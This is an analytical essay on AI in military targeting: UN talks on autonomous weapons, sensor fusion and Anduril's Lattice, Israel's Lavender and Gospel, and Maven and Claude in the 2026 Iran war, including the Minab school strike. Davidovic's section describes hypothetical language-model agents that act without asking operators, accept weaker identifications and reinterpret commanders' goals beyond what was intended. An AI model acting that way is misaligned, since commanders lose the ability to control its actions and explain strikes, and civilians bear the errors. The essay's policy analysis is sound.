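By September the group had added an exclusion under which a system isn't autonomous for this purpose if the staff planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript of September 4, the chair recorded that this phrase means something like a particular formation that the personnel identified, not a class of targets within which the system picks the objects. The American directive draws almost exactly the same line and also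 gives a formation as its example.

Several states disliked the exclusion. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another transcript from that last session, Ireland's delegate called it a loophole because it took no account of time or distance. An officer may correctly identify a group of vehicles at noon, but that assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon then travels and searches. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", to make clear that a person had determined each target and not just the group. Ireland's objection seems right to me, and it also applies to the American definition, because both definitions depend on who chose the target but don't limit how long ago the choice was made.

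### Whether separate software components fall inside

The words "functionally integrated combination" in the UN text are important when targeting is divided into steps. An army could buy its image matching from one company, its ranking from another and its drones from a third, and correctly claim that none of the three products is an autonomous weapon, but the UN wording would still apply to the combination.

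States argued over what "functionally integrated" should mean. The US delegation suggested replacing it with a phrase about "integrative functions" that enable the system to do its tasks, and South Korea took this as a simple clarification. New Zealand's delegate was flexible about the wording as long as it still said that the weapons and components operate together to enable identification, selection and engagement.

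On that understanding, a program can count as part of a weapon system even if it has a separate supplier and contract. If the image matcher passes its result to the ranking program, and the ranking program passes the top-ranked target to a drone that attacks it, the whole chain would seem to be one autonomous weapon system. The translation program that supplied the first clue is a harder case, because it may have finished its work days earlier, for an analyst working on something else. "Operate together" suggests a live connection, which a text file in an archive probably doesn't provide.

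The result changes if an officer between the ranking and the drone selects the vehicle. A person has then intervened in one of the three tasks, so the combination falls outside the characterization. The characterization therefore deals fairly well with a targeting process split among several suppliers, but much less well with one where software prepares everything and a person makes the final choice.

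The chair's emphasis on capability narrows this gap a little, because the final text covers a system that "is capable of" performing the tasks without a person. If an army has built an automatic link from the ranking to the drone but keeps it switched off, the combination might count even while an officer clicks on every vehicle. It wouldn't count if there were no link and the officer had to type the coordinates into another machine. The text could therefore cover one army's system and not another's because only the first has the link, even if the officers in both do equally little thinking.

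### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

For systems it covers, the December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that their use complies with international law. This adds "control" to the American directive's wording, and the draft was more specific about what states should do. They should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, have a human assess the legal obligations, and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can make by itself. The system shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, including by learning during the mission, and people should be able to deactivate it in time.

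Most of these measures limit weapons that choose their own targets. They are sensible, but an officer could satisfy nearly all of them without looking at the intelligence behind a strike. The draft did include one measure on how people use a machine's output, which was that states should reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation more than the evidence warrants. But it applied only to lethal autonomous weapons and didn't cover officers who approve recommendations from decision-support software, who are at least as exposed to automation bias.

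The draft also prohibited outright the use of these weapons if their users can't anticipate and limit the effects as the law of war requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this prohibition essential in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August about the July version. It judged the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty, though it also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

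The text became weaker in the final week. The December draft had said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" weapons that can't comply with the law of war. According to the United Nations transcript of September 3, the chair said this paragraph was removed because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. It matters for the question of separate components because this paragraph most directly concerned making and selling weapons, while much of the rest concerns their use.

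Governments also disagree about what they accepted. Just before the report's adoption, Turkey's delegate said for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting the following week, where Russia's delegate accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods. A requirement that each government interprets for itself is hard to enforce against any of them. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate wouldn't resolve the remaining issues.

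### The November 2026 Review Conference

The experts' report to the treaty's Review Conference in November recommended that states endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Austria and the ICRC wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States and Russia had opposed new binding rules in March, arguing that existing law was enough, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint.

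The conference gave the group two more years to draft an instrument, but didn't settle whether it would be a protocol that binds the states that join it or a set of recommendations that states can ignore. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the agreement as watered down because of opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Because the group works by consensus, any country that builds these weapons can refuse to accept anything stronger than recommendations.

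## Combining intelligence and finding patterns

The American directive and the UN text do not cover most software that isn't connected to a weapon, including two kinds that shape what an approving officer sees. Intelligence fusion combines reports from different sensors and sources into one account of what is where. Pattern analysis uses records of movement, contact or behavior to infer what a person, vehicle or place is likely to be. In the hypothetical strike on one vehicle, the image match was an example of fusion, and the summary of daily stops was a first step in pattern analysis.

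### How fusion works

The sources provide different kinds of information. A radar measures where something is and how fast it moves, but may not distinguish a truck from a bus. A camera can show that it's a truck but may locate it imprecisely. An intercepted call might supply a name and a rough area, and a patrol might report two trucks near a bridge around dusk. CSIS cites reporting that US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024.

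Fusion software first converts the records to the same coordinates, clock and labels. It also needs an estimate of how far off each position might be. Since the records come from different moments, it then estimates where the objects in the older records have moved since. For example, a truck driving north at 60 kilometers an hour should be a kilometer farther north after a minute.

This has to happen before the software can test whether two records concern the same object. The test compares the gap between the records with their likely errors. Suppose a radar places a truck 100 meters along a road, with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 30 meters, and a camera places a truck at 160 meters, with a typical error of 40 meters. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the gap is √(30² + 40²) = 50 meters. The actual gap is 60 meters, or 1.2 typical errors, which would not be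 unusual if both sensors had detected the same truck.

The software merges the records, giving more weight to the more precise sensor. The usual formula weights each position by one over its squared error, which here gives the radar 64% and the camera 36%. The merged record shows one truck at about 122 meters, with a typical error of only 24 meters.

That is an improvement if there was only one truck. If there were two, the software has replaced them with a single truck at a spot where neither is, and has given that position a smaller margin of error than either sensor's. A false match can therefore make a record look more precise, and an officer who checked the stated precision would find nothing wrong.

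Real systems also compare speed, size and radio signals, and they keep comparing as new observations arrive, so two trucks that drive apart should eventually become two records again. But somebody has to decide how alike two records must be to be merged. Navtech Radar's manual page *Track Correlation* describes a radar system that merges tracks when the probability that they are the same target exceeds a set value. A lower value makes the system more likely to merge unrelated tracks, and a higher one makes it miss more true matches. An engineer might choose the value to keep duplicates off a screen, without thinking about strikes.

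Software can also become too confident when its sources aren't independent. If two written reports come from the same informant and the software treats them as separate, it counts the informant twice. More cautious formulas, such as covariance intersection, allow for unknown links between sources, but engineers haven't always used them well. A Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Design Methodologies for 21st Century Entity Correlation* (2021), found that the military's tools ignored differences in the precision, limitations and origins of their sources, so the fused data became less accurate as the sources became more diverse. The tools may have improved since, but patrol reports still don't include a margin of error in meters.

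### Lattice

The American defense company Anduril makes Lattice, software that connects sensors, vehicles and weapons. Lattice is a good public example of fusion because Anduril publishes much of its documentation. It is also about to become more important. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the US Army is extending a command system built on Lattice to I Corps, which commands four divisions and focuses on the Pacific.

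Anduril's *Entities overview* explains that Lattice stores each object as an "entity", a record that may be incomplete. A "track" is an entity that sensors have detected and that friendly forces don't control, such as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or an animal. A "fusion engine" correlates tracks with other sources, and the results appear on a shared map called the common operational picture.

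A record can include information about how reliable it is. The fields listed in Anduril's *Entity* include an ellipse that shows how uncertain the position is, a quality score from 0 to 15, the source of the data, and a label such as "friendly", "suspicious" or "hostile". Object types include "possible person" as well as "person". Whether an officer sees any of this when approving a strike depends on how the screen presents it.

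Lattice also labels each match between records as manual or automated, and a person's match normally outranks the software's. If an operator decides that two tracks are different vehicles, the software won't merge them again. This could have prevented the mistake in the made-up strike if somebody had compared the two vehicles. But a match stored on only one machine in the network outranks a shared one, whether a person or the software made it. An automated match could therefore override, on that machine, a correction that a person had shared from another.

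Giving priority to people is sensible design, but much of the fusion happens without them. Anduril's *Principles* describes how the company's first surveillance towers combined sensor data and triaged suspected threats "independent of a human operator". In July, Seapower (2026) described an underwater sensor running on Lattice that could detect an undersea vehicle and alert the Navy without anyone relaying the message. According to Janes, Anduril has also bought Mimir, a program that correlates tracks and fuses data across a theater of war.

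### Fixed pipelines and agents

As far as outsiders can tell, Lattice fuses data through a fixed pipeline, in which engineers decide beforehand the steps, the data format and which events should raise an alert. By contrast, an agent built on a language model combines the model with tools such as databases and searches. It takes in the situation, plans, acts and checks the result, repeating these steps until it reaches its goal.

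Jovana Davidovic, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, illustrates the difference between an agent and a fixed pipeline in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026). In the example, a commander says during an operation that a hostage may be on one of several trucks. An agent could search all the sensor data and find that three cameras had caught a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. A fixed pipeline couldn't do this unless its engineers had foreseen the request.

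There is no public evidence that Lattice runs on a language model, as Davidovic acknowledges, but Anduril is working on adding language models to it. Anduril's *AI Sorcerer* (2026), a job advertisement from May, is for an engineer to expand how agents can interact with Lattice. Anduril's *Senior Machine Learning Engineer, Frontier AI* mentions language models for use in the platform, and Anduril's *Software Engineer, Agent Platform* (2026), from July, lists "battle-space understanding" among the uses. These advertisements show what the company is trying to build and that it already has an internal framework for agents, but not that a language model decides which tracks belong together.

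### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic argues that four features make agents good at fusion, and that the same features move judgment from people to software.

*Initiative* lets an agent send another drone for a better look, or accept a weaker identification, without going back to the operator. Davidovic imagines an agent that remembers how tree shade once changed a vehicle's apparent color, and so proceeds with less confidence than it would normally need. Engineers fix the points at which a conventional system requests human input, whereas an agent works out when to ask. Even if engineers write a rule about this, the language model has to interpret it.

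*Interpretation* lets an AI agent make sense of evidence that doesn't fit together. If a drone video shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a "small convoy" and an intercepted message mentions fuel for a different number of trucks, the agent might treat the mismatch as a clue. But people may be unable to reconstruct why it read the evidence that way, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a mistake.

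*Goal-directedness* means that an agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" divides the order into smaller goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears. In doing so, it keeps reinterpreting the order, and may do so in ways the commander did not intend.

*Dynamic memory* lets the agent use past events to judge new ones. For example, it might rate a quiet area as more dangerous because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush. The agent could therefore respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer, who would struggle to tell whether it had more information or had made a mistake.

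Davidovic calls what people lose here "normative and epistemic authority". Normative authority is the right and power to make morally and legally important choices, and epistemic authority is the right and obligation to form the beliefs those choices depend on.

Scholars and governments give several reasons for requiring human judgment, including safety, responsibility and human dignity, and they disagree about where in the kill chain a person is needed. Davidovic proposes a minimum that should suit all of them: a person's judgment must form part of the explanation and justification of what happened. Fusion often explains why a military struck one target and not another. If an agent does the fusion, the judgment that best explains the strike is the agent's. She concludes that using these agents for fusion in the kill chain is incompatible with "context-appropriate human judgment and control",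 the phrase in the UN draft, and that militaries can't justifiably use them this way for the foreseeable future. She limits this conclusion to some agents and accepts that others may remain under human control.

Davidovic answers three objections:

- People already exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. She agrees that a person needn't decide every step. But if the agent keeps changing its goals and plans, she argues, neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain the result.
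- People could supervise the agent while it works. She takes this seriously, but thinks it handles too much data for anyone to follow, so the supervision would need another AI system that also interprets what it sees. She leaves open whether people supervising *that* system would be enough.
- A person still makes the final decision to strike. She replies with a comparison. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the crime and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor files charges. To explain the wrongful charge, you would point to what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

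Davidovic then considers two responses. One is to ban these agents from fusion and battle management, which she rejects as unrealistic because they are already spreading through armies and industry. The other is to rethink what human judgment can contribute. On this approach, governments should stop relying on human judgment as the central safeguard where it can't work and is only "window dressing". They should develop better tests, including tests of people and agents working together, and require oversight that includes some control software the language model doesn't interpret. Where they still want human judgment, they should limit how far it can be from the outcome, depending on what they want it to achieve.

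### How much of the argument holds

The prosecutor comparison is the best part of the paper. It shows that someone can make a free and competent decision and still not be the main reason for the result. The argument would also still apply if models improved. If Claude made fewer mistakes than an analyst, Anthropic's case for its ban on grounds of reliability would weaken, but on Davidovic's view the officer would still be choosing from evidence that an agent had selected.

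The comparison doesn't depend on language models, though. In 2026 Haaretz obtained Israeli military documents about Server in the Sky, a program that runs aboard surveillance and strike drones. It detects and classifies targets, determines whether to relay the information to people on the ground, and transfers the tracking of a target to another drone when the first loses sight of it. The program does a good deal on its own, and nothing in the reporting suggests that it uses a language model to do so, so a rule aimed only at language-model agents would not cover it.

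Davidovic could reply that in a fixed system an investigator can find the setting that caused an error, and perhaps the engineer who chose it. The explanation then includes a human judgment, though a distant one. That seems the best reason for treating agents as a special case, and it concerns tracing mistakes more than who was in charge.

Her claim that the agents are incompatible with the UN draft is weaker. The draft calls for human judgment and control over the use of lethal autonomous weapons, but its characterization of these weapons excludes systems that leave the final choice of target to a person. Her argument is more convincing as a reason to extend the rules than as an interpretation of the existing ones.

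She may also overstate how much of the problem is unavoidable. If some control software can run without the language model interpreting it, as she recommends, then how much initiative an agent has is partly a design choice. Engineers could require the system to show the operator any evidence against choosing a target, even if the agent had set that evidence aside. In her comparison, the prosecutor would then have received the alibi video. The operator would still need time to review the evidence, and somebody would have to define what counts as "evidence against" well enough for ordinary code to recognize it.

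The largest uncertainty is empirical, because Davidovic's fusion agents are hypothetical. In June 2026, two months after her paper, the Department of War announced similar agents in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department stresses that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This repeats the third objection. The announcement includes no figures on errors or on how often commanders reject the options.

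Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) gives some support to Davidovic's doubts about supervision. A defense intelligence security official who doesn't work on Agent Network said that tracking how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. But no one has publicly shown such an agent selecting the evidence for an actual strike, so it isn't yet clear how much judgment moves to agents in practice.

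### Lavender and the Gospel

Much more is known about pattern analysis in war, mainly because of two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Fusion comes first here too, since other programs combine and classify the surveillance data before one of these systems, the Gospel, receives it. Pattern-analysis software typically learns from records of people or places that analysts have already labeled as hostile. It finds what these records have in common and scores new cases by how closely they resemble them. Someone sets a threshold, and the software flags every case that scores above it.

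The Gospel recommends buildings, equipment and people as targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. The military wanted it for its speed, because the air force had run out of targets in earlier wars. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the division using it produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, up from 50 per year. A lecturer interviewed by NPR gave a lower estimate of 200 targets in 10 to 12 days, which is still at least fifty times faster than the lecturer's estimate for a team of twenty officers, 50 to 100 targets in 300 days.

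According to a review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, the military had given the Gospel examples of targets but none of the cases that analysts had examined and ruled out, because it had discarded that intelligence. Without such cases, it is hard for software to learn what an innocent building looks like and for its developers to measure how often it flags one. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since fixed this.

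Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that lists people, to +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, which shared the testimony with The Guardian in 2024. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it listed as many as 37,000 men. The full list of inputs isn't public, but +972 found examples for a similar machine in a book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit. They included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, though people displaced by a war might well do the last two.

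According to the officers, the military checked a sample of Lavender's list, found it about 90% accurate, and approved its use on a large scale. If that rate held for all 37,000 men, about 3,700 were misidentified. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Israeli military disputes most of this. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, which challenges the claim that reviewers had only seconds. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of one stage of the war, so it can't be treated as an average, and other staff may have checked the same names before or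 after. But the officers were describing what analysts did, which may have differed from what the directives required. The two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant, and outsiders have no records that would settle it. There are experiments on the separate question of how people behave when they review a machine's recommendations.

### When fighters are rare

Even a good classifier can produce a list with many errors if the people it is meant to identify are rare. In an illustrative example, with numbers that don't describe Lavender, 2% of a population of 1,000,000 are fighters, and the software flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. The list would contain 18,000 fighters and 9,800 other people, so about 35% of the people on it would not be fighters.

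The software flags 18,000 of the 20,000 fighters and 9,800 of the 980,000 other people. The list therefore contains 27,800 people, and 35% of them are not fighters.

The developers could still truthfully call the software 98.8% accurate, because it classifies 988,200 of the million people correctly. Most of these are people who aren't fighters, and they are easy to get right when almost nobody is a fighter. If the software found just as many fighters, it could flag only about 0.2% of the other people, or one in 490, for 90% of the people on the list to be fighters.

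The result also depends on where the military uses the software. If 20% of the population were fighters, the same error rates would make only 4% of the names on the list wrong. For example, a test on men detained near a battle might be a poor guide to how the software would perform on a whole city.

An independent check could remove almost all the non-fighters from the list. Suppose analysts examined all 27,800 people using separate evidence and had the same error rates as the software. They would confirm 16,200 fighters and only 98 of the 9,800 non-fighters. But if they looked at the same phone records that produced the score, they would tend to repeat the software's mistakes, and most of the 9,800 could stay on the list. The number of people wrongly listed therefore depends heavily on whether the Israeli analysts' examinations were really independent.

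### Choosing the threshold

In the example, the 90% and the 1% both depend on where somebody set the software's threshold. Here are two invented alternatives for the same million people.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of the list who aren't fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 14,000 (70%) | 1,960 (0.2%) | 12% |
| Middle | 18,000 (90%) | 9,800 (1%) | 35% |
| Loose | 19,000 (95%) | 29,400 (3%) | 61% |

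Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 4,000 fighters and 7,840 non-fighters, or about two non-fighters for each fighter. Moving from there to the loose threshold adds only 1,000 fighters and 19,600 non-fighters, or nearly twenty for each fighter. A list's average error does not show this difference, because the people added last are much less likely to be fighters than those already on the list.

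Which row is right depends on how much worse it is to attack a civilian than to miss a fighter, and on what happens to the people flagged, so no calculation can settle it. A loose threshold might be defensible if being on the list only means that an analyst reads your file. If it means that an aircraft bombs your house, whoever chooses the threshold is deciding how many civilians to endanger to reach more fighters. An engineer might make that choice weeks before an officer sees the first name. The officer sees one person at a time and may never learn that anyone made it.

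People who aren't on the list are also in danger. Officers told +972 and Local Call that the military often struck suspected militants at home, and that in the first week of the war it allowed up to 15 civilian deaths for one junior militant. The military replied that it assesses the expected harm for each target individually and doesn't strike when that harm would be excessive. But this assessment weighs civilian deaths against the value of killing a militant, so if the target was never a militant, the military has accepted those deaths for no gain.

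The errors don't fall evenly on the population either. Software that looks for similarities to known fighters will tend to flag people who live similar lives, such as their relatives, neighbors and colleagues. One of the officers told +972 that the number of people on Lavender's list kept changing, depending on how broadly the military defined a Hamas operative. With a broader definition, the software began to flag police officers and civil defense workers.

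## Nominating and ranking targets

Even when pattern-analysis software gives a person or object a high score, somebody still has to put that person or object forward as a candidate for attack, which is called target nomination. Staff also compare the candidate with others and check whether they are allowed to strike it. Software now does some of this work. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 war on Iran.

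### From detection to nomination

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a vehicle beside a warehouse. The military then has a few pixels with a label and a score. Five tasks usually follow before an officer can approve a strike, though their order varies.

| Task | What software can produce | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the object | A label such as "missile launcher", a score and similar images | Whether the evidence is good enough |
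| Check it against lists | Matches with known targets and protected sites | Whether the lists are current, and what to do about a near match |
| Rank it | A place among the other candidates | What the ranking should reward, and when to depart from it |
| Match it to available forces | Aircraft and weapons in range, with estimated damage | Which option to use, or whether to wait |
| Draft the legal assessment | A summary of the facts and the relevant rules | Whether the attack is lawful |

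The list check is the easiest to automate because it mostly compares coordinates, but people can easily misread the result. If the software finds no protected site at a location, there may be none, or there may be one that nobody recorded.

The legal assessment depends heavily on the earlier tasks. The law of war allows attacks only on military targets, forbids those likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and requires attackers to take feasible precautions, including checking what they are about to hit. A language model can draft an assessment in seconds, but if the file describes a school as a barracks, the strike will look lawful. To catch the mistake, a lawyer reviewing the draft would have to ask what evidence shows that the building is a barracks and how recent that evidence is.

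Targets chosen well in advance get further checks. Former military leaders described the usual procedure in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of targets built over decades. Military lawyers scrutinize the list, and reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Another step, "target vetting", checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes it as optional. A target could apparently stay on the list for years and pass a legal review without anyone gathering new evidence about it.

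### What Maven consists of

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, is the lead contractor for Maven. The system is named after Project Maven, the Pentagon's first major AI initiative, and combines computer vision with other machine learning and data integration (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Its data come from satellites, drones, other military sensors, social media and commercial data brokers, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). The vision models pick out objects of interest in images, and other functions help staff decide what to do about them. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding.

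The military added language models later. Anthropic's Claude has been part of Maven on classified networks since July 2025, according to GZERO Media (2026). After a vision model finds a truck in a photograph, a language model can read the reports about the truck, answer an analyst's questions and write a summary. The Brennan Center reports that the military used Claude to speed up target analysis, produce other intelligence and simulate battlefield scenarios. It also reports that the Pentagon used AI in Iran to locate targets, rank them and evaluate whether striking them was legal, but doesn't specify which of these tasks Claude performed.

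The military could process five times as many targets a day with language models, according to GZERO Media's summary of an interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven. The summary gives no starting figure and doesn't explain whether "process" means nominating targets or properly checking them, which are very different tasks.

### What the performance figures measure

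Maven's most impressive result is a reduction in staff. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which has tried out the system in large exercises, used it with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues, who cite a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco for this result, also write that Maven cut the time needed by a factor of 100. This may be the same saving described in another way, since the ratio of 2,000 people to 20 is also 100.

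This is strong evidence that Maven saves labor, though some of the savings must come from two decades of better drones, networks and computers. Kahn and colleagues don't report how many wrong targets either group produced, so the comparison is weak evidence about mistakes. An exercise with staged targets would also be a poor way to measure them.

The Brennan Center reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms could correctly identify a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and only 30% in snow. Air Force Times traces such figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and adds that human analysts scored 84%. It describes the 60% as an overall rate for "objects", not tanks in good weather, so the description of the figure has changed a little as people repeated it.

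Both versions date from before Claude was added to Maven, and the vision models have probably improved since. The figures also measure how well software recognizes things in pictures and don't measure how well analysts do when they use it. An analyst who checks Maven's labels might do better than 84%, or might do worse by trusting them too much.

Supporters of Maven also claim that it makes strikes more precise and so protects civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for this. A rise in deaths after the military adopted Maven wouldn't prove that Maven caused it, since the number of strikes and the rules for them may have changed too. But those who claim the benefit should have to prove it, and the Pentagon has the strike records that could support their claim.

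### Maven in the war on Iran

American officials have publicly confirmed that AI helped with targeting in the US and Israeli attack on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. The military said it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data in seconds, according to Common Dreams' *Did US Military Rely on AI Targeting for Bombing of Iranian School?* Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed this and insisted that humans make the final decisions on targets, Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* reports. Senior officials also said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. At a Senate hearing in April, Hegseth listed "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI provides an advantage, Good Morning America reported.

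American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal count of over 3,000 in the first days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, puts the later total at 13,500 and says Maven supported almost all of these strikes. "Supported" could mean that Maven found the target, or only that someone looked at it on Maven's map.

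The claims about speed come mostly from the press. Bloomberg reported that Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Kahn and colleagues write that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, but their source is Manson, so this may not be independent confirmation. It seems safe to believe that Maven made targeting much faster, but nobody has published records that show how much of the time saved had previously gone into checking.

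Claude's role is less certain. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces struck about that many targets that day, so the figure is hard to interpret. Claude may have proposed new targets, ranked ones already on Central Command's list, or just helped run the software that processed them. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the company's software had been used to select targets. This is plausible, because Anthropic can't read the military's prompts.

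Claude may not have been the only language model in use. *Release the Minab Report*, an opinion piece in Truthdig, reports that a lawsuit over a data center revealed that the military had also used xAI's Grok in the war. Its author accepts that outsiders cannot tell whether Grok helped choose any particular target.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

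Reuters (2026) reported in March that President Trump first blamed Iran without evidence, then said he would accept the inquiry's result. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. By late September the United States still hadn't officially acknowledged responsibility or released its investigation, though Cooper had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials.

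They agree that the data were out of date. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances divided it from the neighboring base by 2017, and a 2018 image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings, according to Bloomberg's investigation, as recounted in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

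One analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

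The accounts are less clear about the human checks. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't known whether anyone began the optional vetting. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", people had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Bloomberg found that no specialist in civilian harm had reviewed the site. Central Command's team for that work had shrunk from ten people to one after Hegseth ordered cuts.

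Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The legal duty to take those precautions applies however the target got onto the list.

Semafor's sources said in March that humans, not AI, were at fault. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several failures. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The error was in the military's records before Maven processed them, and no evidence has emerged that Maven mistook a school for a base on its own. But some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that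 it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed that its software was at fault. If these reports are accurate, some staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir didn't consider its responsibility.

CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence, while Bloomberg's said Maven failed to raise one about Minab. The reports may conflict, or they may concern different software or different kinds of warning. If no alert appeared, better software might have saved the school, but another alert might not have helped if staff had already seen one and ignored it.

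Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians are using a building. The military has also added more public sources and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. Palantir now emphasizes civilian protection in its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The changes seem to address only part of the Minab error, because Maven still can't correct the official database and an analyst's discovery could fail to reach it.

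Congress has added little to the facts so far. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI played in selecting targets and making legal determinations. On September 16 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, held a hearing on military AI. Its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed five witnesses, all from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control when AI recommends targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warnings were informed opinion about a general danger. The hearing, held two days before Bloomberg published its findings, couldn't establish what happened in Minab.

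The Pentagon's investigators may know much more. Their findings reached Central Command in April, according to CNN. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further study. Until the Pentagon publishes the report, outsiders can't tell whether software moved the compound up the list, whether a language model wrote any of the compound's file, or what the person who approved the strike saw.

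### How a ranking decides what people see

Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself. But even if a person approved every strike in Iran, someone or something had to determine which candidates that person saw first. Here are three invented candidates, each scored out of ten for value and confidence.

| Candidate | Military value | Confidence in identification | Years since anyone checked |
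|---|---|---|---|
| Barracks | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Coastal radar | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Fuel truck | 5 | 9 | 0 |

If the software adds value and confidence, the barracks comes first with 16 points, ahead of the radar with 15 and the truck with 14. If it also subtracts one point for each year since the last check, the barracks falls to 9 and the radar leads. If it also counts confidence double, the truck leads with 23 points, ahead of the radar with 21 and the barracks with 17.

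All three rules are defensible, and each ranks a different target first. Suppose only one missile is available and the officer sees only the top-ranked target. The officer might reasonably approve whichever target appeared, but the scoring rule would have determined which one the missile hit.

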